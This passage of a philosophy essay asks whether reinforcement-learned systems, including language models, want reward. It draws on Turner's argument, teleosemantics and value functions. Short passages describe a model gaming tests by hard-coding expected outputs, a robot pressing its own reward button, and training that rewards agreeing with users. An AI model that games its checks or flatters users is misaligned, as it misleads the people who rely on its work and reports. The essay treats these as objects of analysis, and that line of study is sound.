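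The update is also the same whatever caused the reward, whether the scanner responded to a tag on a parcel or to a scrap of red card. After enough updates like this, the robot will almost always turn left at the fork, but we can't infer from these updates that it turns left in order to get the reward.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued from this mechanism in 2022 that trained policies generally don't aim at reward. Turner holds that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. If somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the network recognises rubbish, locates the bin and moves the arm just before each reward, so training strengthens those computations. It would strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if some computation about reward had contributed to the action. Turner later specified that the argument was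 about policy-gradient methods and similar algorithms that don't plan with a model of the environment.

Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. We could test the robot by putting red card down one corridor and an untagged parcel down the other. But a robot that simply likes red things would also choose the card, so we would then have to change the scanner to reward blue tags, let the robot find out, and see whether it switched to blue without further training. The R-max robot would switch once it had corrected its table, but a robot with a fixed habit of approaching red things would not.

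An obvious objection to Turner is that training selects policies for getting a lot of reward, so we should expect those policies to want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to do that. People want food, friends and many other things that used to go along with genetic success. Similarly, if the robot gets +1 exactly when it reaches a parcel, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching parcels.

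I think the analogy succeeds against the claim that selecting for something *must* produce a desire for it. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they had no desire for genetic success that evolution could favor, whereas a system that can think about reward could have a desire for reward that training favors. Selection can also favor a desire for reward over a desire for the things that usually accompany it, if they don't always occur together during training. If the robot sometimes gets +1 for a scrap of card with no parcel attached, a policy that pursues only parcels will earn less than one that pursues reward.

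<!-- -->

### Exploration and convergence theorems

Another argument for the view appeals to convergence theorems, which are proofs that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, starts from the rewarding states and repeatedly passes their value back to the states that lead to them. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. With enough repetitions, the algorithm would send you there to take it. Turner argues that real learners don't meet the theorems' conditions because they don't try everything. People can avoid addiction by never taking the drug, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

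Brafman and Tennenholtz make similar assumptions about exploration. They accept that an agent can learn what to do in a state only if it can visit that state often enough to compare the options, and they think their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. Their proof also requires a great many visits. Before the agent treats the consequences of an action as known, it must have tried the action in that state roughly

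$$\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3$$

times, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of steps it plans ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. With ten states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, this comes to 64 billion tries. A practical version could use a much lower threshold, but the proof would no longer cover it. For a language model, where the state is all the text so far, most states occur only once.

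Turner's reply therefore answers the theorems, but it doesn't show that a learner will never find a way to get reward without doing the task. Turner accepts that if a robot happened to press its own reward button while exploring, training would make it more likely to press the button again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does. By then, Turner expects, a robot that cares about clearing rubbish will avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. This argument is weaker than the one from the update rule because it assumes that the robot already has a stable goal, can foresee how training would alter it and wants to prevent this.

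Even when a convergence theorem applies, it is a result about behaviour. Always turning left may be the best way to get reward at the fork, but the policy can turn left every time without having any internal state that is about reward.

### Policies that keep track of reward

Turner's critics replied that many algorithms, such as R-max, do plan over reward. Turner had already accepted that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner and the critics disagreed about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Its reward depends only on the result of the game.

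One critic argued that AlphaZero as a whole aims at reward, and that the network only saves it from searching to the end of every game. As evidence, the critic noted that programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain, which fits a reward that depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that the search mostly relies on the network's learned estimates, so the program might be aiming at something that was correlated with reward in training, such as winning. Ordinary games probably can't settle this, since winning always brings the reward. We would have to change the reward without retraining the network and see whether the program played differently.

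Another reply is a bigger problem for Turner because it involves policy-gradient training itself. Suppose a network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If we stop training and then move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left. Now suppose a network has a memory, receives its past rewards as inputs, and is trained in an environment where the reward sometimes switches levers. It can learn to change levers after, say, five failures in a row, and it will still do this after its parameters stop changing.

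The second network receives reward as an input, which affects what it does next. The same training method produced a policy that responds to missing reward much as a person would who wanted the payout and had begun to suspect it had moved. The update rule therefore doesn't rule out policies that pursue reward. Whether it produces one depends on the inputs, the environment, and what the network can learn.

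### Models that already have the concept of reward

Turner's original argument also depended on when a system learns about reward. A robot that starts with random parameters has no concept of reward, so reward can't be its reason for first putting rubbish away. Turner thought the robot was no more likely to start doing this for reward than to start doing it to make the walls blue. By the time the robot could understand reward, training would have given it other goals.

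Language models are different because the text they are first trained on includes material about reinforcement learning and AI systems that seek reward. When a model first attempts a coding problem, it may already be able to reason about how a grader will score its answer. Training can strengthen this reasoning if it helps the model get a high score.

By 2025, Turner had accepted this point and withdrawn the argument about timing. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because models may have learned the idea that clever AIs want reward and come to act on it. But Turner still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a model that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task and tampers with the signal to get it.

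Turner distinguishes this from another common problem, in which a model cheats on a task to get a better score. For example, a model might write a program that only outputs the expected answers to a set of tests. It may have done this because it wanted reward, or just to pass the tests. If the model writes that it wants "high reward", this is some evidence for the first explanation, but it could be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or it could want reward as a means to something else. Researchers have run experiments to separate these explanations, with mixed results for the view that models seek reward.

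### Which agents want reward

The view fits R-max and other agents that choose actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. If such an agent changes its estimate of where the reward is, it changes what it does without any new training. There is also a good case that the view fits the network that remembers its past rewards, at least while somebody supplies them.

This view doesn't fit the original robot at the fork, because nothing in that robot's network tracks reward. Butlin would still count reward as the learning system's goal, but only as a standard for judging the system's outputs. Butlin explicitly distinguishes such a standard from the goal a person has in mind when they act, and a standard doesn't by itself combine with L to turn the wheels.

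The view may or may not be true of a language model trained by policy gradients. The model doesn't normally receive its reward as an input, so the view is true only if the model has its own beliefs about what the grader rewards and chooses its answers accordingly. The desire would then be an internal state that training had produced or strengthened, with reward as its object.

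## The view that past rewards fix what a deployed model's states mean

The deployed robot still turns left when L is active, although nobody has rewarded it since the engineers removed the scanner. This is awkward for the view that the robot wants reward. If it desires a +1, a left turn can't satisfy that desire however the parcels and tags are arranged, because there is no scanner to log anything. Every belief that guides the deployed robot then has a success condition that nothing in the building can meet, so none of those beliefs would be true even if the robot delivered every parcel.

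It doesn't help to define satisfaction as getting at least as much reward as any alternative would have brought. Without a scanner, every action brings zero reward, so every action satisfies the desire and every belief is true. On either definition, the truth of the robot's beliefs no longer depends on what is in the corridor.

One could say that the robot wants whatever *would* earn a +1 if the scanner were still there, but this requires a reason to choose that scanner over, say, one that reads blue tags. The obvious reason is that the old scanner shaped L. This leads to the historical view, on which the model's states got their content from what earned reward in training and keep it after the rewards stop.

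### What learning recruited a state to indicate

Dretske's account of belief is an early version of this view. Butlin states it as three conditions on an internal state R, a feature of the environment E and a type of behaviour B:

1. R correlates with E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and learning connects the state to pecking. The connection forms because the state correlates with pellets, so Dretske holds that the state has come to represent them. If the same state later makes the bird peck at a red bead, it misrepresents the bead as a pellet. A theory based on correlation alone would have trouble calling this a mistake, because the state correlates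 to some extent with everything that can trigger it.

During the robot's training, L correlated with both red tags and parcels on the left. The scanner responded to tags, so a turn towards an untagged parcel would have earned nothing, and a turn towards a loose tag would have earned +1. This suggests that learning recruited L to indicate tags. But the tags were there only because the parcels were, so the parcels also help to explain why left turns earned rewards. Dretske's third condition requires only that the correlation be *part* of the explanation, so it doesn't settle whether L indicates tags or parcels.

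In animals, what Dretske calls a pure desire explains why the learning took place. But the three conditions don't require the desire to continue once the link exists, so the account can apply to a robot whose training is over.

Daniel Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin replied that without the learning requirement, thermostats and a plant called the scarlet gilia would count as agents. Thermostats have internal states that correlate with low temperatures and switch on the heating, and the gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer. This reply supports requiring learning for agency more strongly than for content.

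### Functions and successes

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows for more than one source of content. He starts from biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by doing so, which is why there are still hearts. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

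Shea therefore specifies which processes count. An outcome is a "task function" of a system if it meets two requirements. First, the system must produce it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Second, either somebody designed the system to produce it, or it was stabilised by evolution, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping an organism alive.

Shea uses task functions to determine which of a system's outputs count as successes, then explains those successes by correct representation. In success semantics, desires determine what counts as a success. Suppose the robot can reach tagged parcels from either end of the building, in bright or dim light, and that training strengthened its ability to do so. Reaching them is then a task function, and we can ask what L must correspond to for the robot to succeed. Removing the scanner makes no difference to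 the answer, because it doesn't change how the robot was trained.

### Papineau's combination of selection and desire

Papineau keeps desires in the theory. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, he starts by defining a desire's satisfaction condition as the result for which selection favoured the desire. This selection can happen within one animal's lifetime, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. Beliefs have no results of their own, and their normal purpose is to help bring about whatever the accompanying desires are for. Whyte's first principle then gives beliefs their truth conditions, and the account avoids the circle because selection has already fixed what satisfies the desires.

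Papineau doesn't derive the contents of beliefs from selection too, because selection can favour false beliefs. Perhaps evolution has disposed people who face an unavoidable fight to believe that they won't be hurt, because those who believe this don't flinch. If a belief's truth condition were whatever held when selection favoured it, this belief would be true in many cases where the person gets hurt. Papineau imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unharmed than win. The belief leads Cuthbert into battle, where he is injured. His desire to stay unharmed goes unsatisfied, which shows that the belief was false even though selection favoured it.

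The same thing could happen in training if human raters give high scores to answers that agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. Training might then strengthen a state that makes the model endorse the user's opinion in both cases. If past rewards alone determined the state's content, it would be hard to call it a false belief that the user is right, since it did exactly what earned the reward. Papineau could call it false only if the model also had some desire, such as to give good advice, that the state caused it to frustrate.

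Papineau's account also suggests a different role for reward, which recalls Turner's comparison with evolution. People keep eating chocolate when they know it does nothing for their reproductive success, because they want chocolate. If reward in training corresponds to reproductive success, a trained system would desire the outcomes that earned reward, such as reaching tags, and reward would only explain how the system came to have those desires.

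This view still requires a fact about which outcome training favoured. Papineau describes a woman who keeps feeling a desire to visit a certain spot in a park and doesn't know whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. He holds that the desire is for whichever past effect caused it to persist. With the robot, we can at least ask whether it would have received the +1 without the parcel, and it would have. We can't answer the same kind of question about the woman so easily, because nobody designed the mechanism that reinforced her desire.

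### Why a frozen system can still act

Content that comes from the past would be of little use to success semantics if a system stopped acting when it stopped learning. Butlin argues that it doesn't, using a comparison between AlexNet, the image classifier, and DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games in work published in 2015. DQN received the pixels on the screen as input and the game score as reward. It estimated the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$, meaning the cumulative reward it could expect to follow, and learned by reducing this error:

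$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose our robot learns in the same way and has to open a door, which gives no reward, to enter a room that gives a reward of 1. All its estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. When the robot first enters the room, the error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the estimate for entering rises to 0.5. The next time it opens the door, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.225. The robot learns to open the door because this lets it enter the room and get the reward.

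AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. But it meets Dretske's three conditions, since its internal pattern for pandas came to produce the output "panda" because that pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak for agency, which requires learning that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards.

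Butlin defines agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of causal history. A frozen DQN still presses a button because pressing it led to points during training, so it still acts. The definition also implies that such systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. One could instead say that only a system that can still learn in this way is an agent, so that engineers end its agency when they freeze it.

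Butlin argues that defining actions by what happens in the system at the time would make it hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning about a given output. One could distinguish them by the estimates of future reward that DQN computes and AlexNet doesn't, but on a historical view, DQN's numbers are estimates of reward only because of the training that produced them.

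DQN is an easier case than the robot. An Atari game still keeps score after training ends, so a frozen DQN can do well or badly by the original standard. The robot no longer has a scanner, so if its goal is literally to accumulate reward, it now fails whatever it does, and the problem of unsatisfiable conditions returns. For the robot, the historical view needs a different standard, such as bringing about the kinds of outcome that used to earn reward.

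Butlin also discusses a mimic, a second network trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement learner does in every state. Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent, because its training rewarded it only for matching examples. The value of opening doors explains the mimic's behaviour only indirectly, through the reinforcement learner that supplied those examples.

This may be the right way to use the word "agent", but it makes past reward less plausible as a *desire*. The two networks could have the same internal states and open the same doors for as long as they run. If a desire is something that combines with beliefs to cause actions, it's hard to see how one of them could have it and the other lack it. (In practice, the different training might well produce different internal states, but then those states, and not the history, would be our reason for treating the two differently.)

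### What training gives a language model

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the historical approach to language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world even if nobody interprets them, and they set two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

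They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People wrote the training text, and what they wrote depends on how the world is. The model's connection with the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training scores a model only on predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences adds a standard of success outside the text. In their simplified example, which uses direct preference optimization, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. This strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about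 the facts. A model that often makes things up can still have such states, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

In the example, the judges rank answers only by truth. Real judges have to rely on what they believe or can look up. If they rate a convincing falsehood highly, training strengthens the states that produced it. In such cases, we have to ask whether the states acquired the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what raters will accept, much like asking whether L is about parcels or tags. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

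More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough by itself in some areas. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they altered this activity so that it encoded one of the opponent's squares as the player's, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training had given these states the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helps to predict legal moves.

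This account requires selection, but reward is only one way to select. Othello-GPT learned without any reward, and direct preference optimization doesn't need a separate reward model. The account doesn't require desires either, since a model could meet both conditions for content without wanting anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether language models have any mental states, and Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs during training never affect their later inputs.

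Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. This conclusion treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The same mistake can be made about models trained on reward.

### Accidental duplicates and copied weights

Historical views have a well-known odd consequence. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical replica of a living person. The replica has no history of learning or evolution, so on these views its brain states are not about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would lack content,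 because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. A short period of further training would begin to give it such a past.

Butlin accepts the corresponding verdict about agency. Papineau accepts the verdict about content, though he admits that most philosophers find it absurd. He argues that the theory is an attempt to discover what representation is, not to capture our ordinary concept of it. Such discoveries can overturn ordinary judgements. For example, when people learned to classify liquids by how their molecules are arranged, they had to count glass as a liquid. This defence seems reasonable if the theory is otherwise successful. But the philosopher Rosa Cao points out that historical accounts also fit poorly with how psychologists and neuroscientists work, since they attribute representations freely.

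An accidental duplicate's states lack content only if we add to success semantics the claim that the content of desires depends on their history. Without that claim, if the trained robot wants parcels now, a duplicate with the same present states would presumably want them too, and its L would have the same success condition.

Copies matter more in practice, since companies run the same trained parameters on many machines at once. Unlike the Swamp LLM, a copy has its parameter values because of the training, so it seems natural to let it inherit the original's functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly allow that when engineers build a frozen language model into a larger system that handles images, the larger system inherits whatever content the language model already had.

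This is a problem for Butlin's view of the mimic. Copying a file is no more sensitive to the value of opening doors than supervised learning is, but a copied DQN presumably acts if the original does. Butlin could reply that copying preserves the structure that reinforcement learning built, while the mimic's training builds a new one. That difference is real, but relying on it makes agency depend on whether engineers copied a network's parameters or its behaviour, even if the results are identical.

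### A different reward, or a different building

Further training can change a state's function. Suppose the robot moves to a second building, where engineers resume its training with a scanner that logs +1 for charging points. The charging points happen to be red, so L is active when there is one on the left. The robot already turns left almost every time, and almost every turn earns +1. The training program subtracts the average reward, now about 1, from each reward, so the parameters barely change.

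After a year of this, L may or may not mean that there is a charging point on the left. Dretske's second condition requires the system to *learn* the behaviour, and the robot learned to turn left in the first building, so L would still be about tags. A theorist who thinks content also depends on what keeps a link in place would say that L is now about charging points, since training would have weakened the link if charging points had brought no reward. On this second view, L's content changed while the robot stayed almost exactly the same. This is consistent, but it makes the content less useful for explaining what the robot does.

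Now suppose the robot goes to a third building without further training. The parcels there have no tags, and the fire extinguishers are red. L becomes active near an extinguisher, and the robot drives up to it. If L is about tags or parcels, it is mistaken, and the historical view can explain how a system can be wrong when nobody is scoring it. But if L is about anything red enough to trigger the old scanner, it may be correct. The training record fits all of these readings to some degree. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept.

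Many of the sentences a language model processes are new to it, so a historical theory can't require that training selected a separate state for each one. Papineau addresses this problem for people by proposing that beliefs have parts, such as the concepts of snow and whiteness, and that each part makes a regular contribution to the conditions for successful action. The parts acquired their functions in the past, and new combinations get their contents from the parts. Applying this account to a language model requires evidence that its internal states combine in a similar way.

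A recent alternative makes current use more important than training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that its parts have the function of contributing to this, even if nobody understands them. Roman concrete resists seawater because of minerals that the Romans knew nothing about, but on this account the minerals still had a function. If the owner of the third building uses the robot to inspect fire extinguishers, L would have the function of indicating extinguishers, and a Swamp LLM would acquire functions as soon as people began to use it. The main argument for the proposal is that researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to explain how well a model does its current job. That is a good reason to study such functions, but the proposal makes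 what L means depend on what the robot's owner wants.

### A function in place of a desire

The historical view solves the problem of unsatisfiable conditions. Past rewards set a standard that the deployed robot can meet or fail, and we can often work out this standard without knowing what the robot believes. A history of reward also explains why L is connected to the wheels, but it is not a state of the robot and can't combine with L to turn them. Similarly, a heart's history gives it the function of pumping blood without giving it a desire to do so.

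The accounts of Dretske, Shea, and Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore replace success semantics more than they defend it. On these accounts, L's content depends on what L was useful for in training, and it would be the same whether or not the robot wanted anything. This may be a good theory of content for machines, but it is teleosemantics, and anyone who adopts it no longer needs to find something to fill the desire role.

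Papineau's theory does keep the desire role, but it requires more of the robot. Papineau distinguishes creatures with beliefs and desires from insects, whose needs trigger fixed routines that new information hardly affects. Desires vary so that a creature pursues different results at different times, and beliefs vary so that it can choose suitable means. The robot at the fork has one state and one response, which makes it more like the insects. A robot that plans with a map is a better candidate. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can, in a sense, act for reasons. If such a robot has a separate state that sends it after parcels on some days and charging points on others, its training history could determine what that state is for. The state itself would be the desire, and it would keep guiding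 the robot after the rewards stopped.

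## The view that value functions, critics and reward models are desires

A planning robot that fetches parcels on some days and looks for charging points on others must have something inside it that ranks one destination above the other. Many reinforcement learners do this with a number. Training often produces networks that estimate how good a situation, an action or an answer is, and some of them keep producing estimates after the rewards stop. Unlike the reward itself, these estimates can be states of the agent that exist before it acts.

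### Where each number sits

In reinforcement learning, reward is different from value, which is the reward to expect from here on and is what a value function estimates. Drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding while grinding the beans isn't, but Haas (2023) points out in *The Evaluative Mind* that grinding the beans has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

DQN, a program that plays Atari games, uses a value function to choose its actions, pressing the button with the highest $Q(s,a)$. The network that computes these values stays in the deployed system, which couldn't act without it.

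In an actor-critic system, a policy called the actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. The training program uses the critic's estimates to set how strongly it reinforces the actor's actions. The actor can act without the critic, so engineers usually discard the critic at deployment. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was an exception, because it kept a value network to evaluate the positions its search reached.

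A reward model is further removed from the system's actions, because engineers use it to score a language model's answers during training and don't normally deploy it with the language model. The last candidate, the implicit reward, is a quantity rather than a network. We can calculate it by comparing a trained model with an earlier version of itself.

### One temporal-difference update

Critics commonly use temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. Haas illustrates this with a weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 60% when asked on Tuesday. Temporal-difference learning uses Tuesday's forecast to lower the estimate for future Mondays with similar weather, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

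The temporal-difference error has the same form as the error that DQN learned from, with the values of states in place of the values of actions:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ is the new one. Suppose we give the robot a critic, which values the fork at 0.5 and the loading bay on the left at 0.9. The robot turns left and reaches the bay, which brings no reward yet. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is

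$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.31$$

If each update corrects half of the error, the value of the fork rises from 0.5 to 0.655. The same error also trains the actor. If left and right were equally likely before, and the step size is 1, the score for left rises by $0.31 \times 0.5 = 0.155$ and the score for right falls by the same amount. The robot's probability of turning left rises from 0.5 to about 0.58 because of the critic's estimates, before any reward has arrived.

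### The reward implicit in a policy

Engineers often train a language model to get a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite a standard result about this kind of training. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

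$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Direct preference optimization relies on this, so it needs no separate reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is the log-ratio term, with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.04, its implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. With the same $\beta$, an answer whose probability is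 halved has an implicit reward of about −0.07.

However, we can calculate an implicit reward for any policy, including one trained only to predict text, and the policy is always optimal for that reward under the same penalty. The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. If we use the trained model as its own reference, every implicit reward is zero, though the model's behaviour is exactly the same. So the formula describes how training changed the model's probabilities, and we'd need other evidence that the model wants anything.

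Xu and colleagues also tried using a version of the log-ratio to guide reasoning. At each paragraph of a solution to a maths problem, three language models produced four continuations, and the log-ratio determined which to keep. Average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. At least in this setting, the implicit reward was a poor guide to which continuations would help the model succeed.

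### Applying the four tests

The first two tests are whether a candidate is a state of the agent and whether it combines with beliefs to cause action. The implicit reward does badly on both, because a model doesn't calculate the log-ratio when it writes an answer, and the reference model need not be running anywhere. It arguably fails the fourth test too. A single answer can have a low implicit reward, but the policy as a whole can never fall short of a standard derived from that policy.

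An external reward model fails the first test if the agent is only the language model. But if engineers deploy the two together, so that the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, the reward model helps cause what the combined system does. A critic that engineers discard after training can't be a desire of the deployed policy, and during training it changes the policy only after the policy has acted. A critic that guides search passes both tests. *Reward Function Design* notes that plans in actor-critic systems generally depend on the learned value function and not on the true reward.

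DQN's value function causes actions, but it isn't clear what beliefs it combines with. Suppose the robot at the fork has a single estimate of 0.9 for turning left. This number reflects both where the left turn leads and how good that place is. If builders swap the two rooms, the estimate will be wrong, but nothing in the robot determines whether it had a false belief about the route or a desire for the wrong room. A robot with a map and a separate value for each room avoids this problem, because we can change the values and keep the map fixed, as with R-max.

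In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes a similar distinction, but to ask what could feel good or bad to a machine. AlphaGo's value network evaluates possible positions and influences the choice of moves that lead to them. DQN's action values are the final result of its evaluation, so Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation.

All the candidates have trouble with the third test, which requires a satisfaction condition that doesn't presuppose the contents of beliefs. A trained network assigns the value of 0.9 to a pattern of internal activity, not to a labelled room. Saying that the robot wants whatever the pattern represents presupposes the content that success semantics was supposed to explain. If the robot instead wants the reward that the number predicts, then once deployed it has a desire that nothing can satisfy.

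### The objection that value estimates are beliefs

Suppose the robot's run ends at the loading bay without any reward. No further value can follow, so the error is $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$, and a critic that corrects half of it will lower its estimate of the bay's value from 0.9 to 0.45. This is how a belief should respond to evidence. Someone who wants bread and finds the bakery closed stops believing that they can get it there, but usually wants it just as much. A value estimate is supposed to match the rewards the agent will get, and training changes the estimate when it doesn't.

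Sripada makes the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. The reward function captures the agent's aims, and the agent's value representations are predictions of future reward. An agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. Sripada treats inaccurate value estimates as a kind of ignorance. He also compares reinforcement learning with Bayesian learning, matching value representations to degrees of belief and the reward function to the measure of their accuracy.

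One reply is that nothing corrects the estimates once engineers freeze the system. The robot will keep returning to the bay however often it finds nothing there, which looks like a stubborn desire. But when people lose the ability to form new memories, their old beliefs don't become desires. The frozen robot seems to have an outdated belief about where reward is. As with R-max, a better candidate for the desire is the procedure that sends the robot wherever the estimate is highest.

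A better reply is that some desires do respond to evidence. A person may want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it has. So a state that changes with experience isn't necessarily just a belief. But this shows only that value estimates *could* be desires, and we would still need a reason to think that they are.

### The case for actor-critic systems

The reward theory of desire offers such a reason. On this theory, to want something is for that thing to be disposed to drive a certain kind of learning signal, and Tan argues that actor-critic systems can meet this condition. Dopamine illustrates what the signal has to do, though the signal doesn't have to be dopamine. In a 2001 experiment, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex changed so that it processed that tone better. When the experimenters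 blocked the dopamine receptors there, the change didn't occur.

In an actor-critic system, the temporal-difference error has a similar role, because it changes the actor whenever outcomes are better or worse than the critic predicted. This partly answers the objection about accuracy, because although the critic's estimate may well be a belief, the original reward theory identifies the desire with the system's standing tendency to treat certain outcomes as rewards. Pober's revised theory identifies desire with *expected* reward, which makes the critic a better candidate for a desire.

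The argument has two limits. First, it requires the system to represent outcomes as rewards. Tan uses teleosemantics to explain how the system can do this, so the contents of its representations don't come from its desires. Second, the argument applies most naturally to systems that are still learning. A frozen policy has lost its training program, unlike a sleeping person, who can still learn from reward.

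Language models with frozen parameters may be a partial exception, because they can still learn within a conversation. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found a process like temporal-difference learning inside Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. If a prompt supplies rewards, a frozen model might therefore have something like the learning signal that the reward theory requires.

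### Innate rewards or acquired goals

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, traces the difficulty to two demands on reward. Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that updates value estimates and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. It is hard to find one thing in people that meets both demands.

Nativists identify reward with innate signals that things like food, sex and injury trigger. This view suits the first demand, because a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese can learn to value the sound without any sophisticated goals. But it implies that people pursue science or love only to get more of these signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them, whereas we tend to regard such compulsive behaviour as a problem.

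The goal-based view identifies reward with progress towards what the agent wants for its own sake. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, develop a version based on the way bodies regulate temperature and hunger. An animal represents its current state $x$ and a desired state $x^*$, called a setpoint, and an action's reward is the amount by which it brings the animal closer:

$$r = \lVert x^* - x \rVert - \lVert x^* - x' \rVert$$

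Here $x'$ is the state after the action. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its distance from the setpoint is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink, and as it drinks, each further unit of water is less rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

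A setpoint resembles an ordinary desire much more than a value estimate does. It guides action and can go unsatisfied, and the animal doesn't revise it merely because it hasn't reached it. De Font-Reaulx objects that the view leads to a regress. People seem to acquire new goals by learning, but learning needs a target, and the goal was meant to be that target. Success semantics also needs an account of what makes one coordinate of $x^*$ about water, since a setpoint for hydration presupposes an internal state that represents hydration.

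### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal separates the two roles by treating the reward signal as evidence about a further quantity, called basic value, which the agent represents and tries to obtain. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where light on the retina changes our representation of how far away an object is, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, the taste of cheese would be evidence that eating cheese has basic value.

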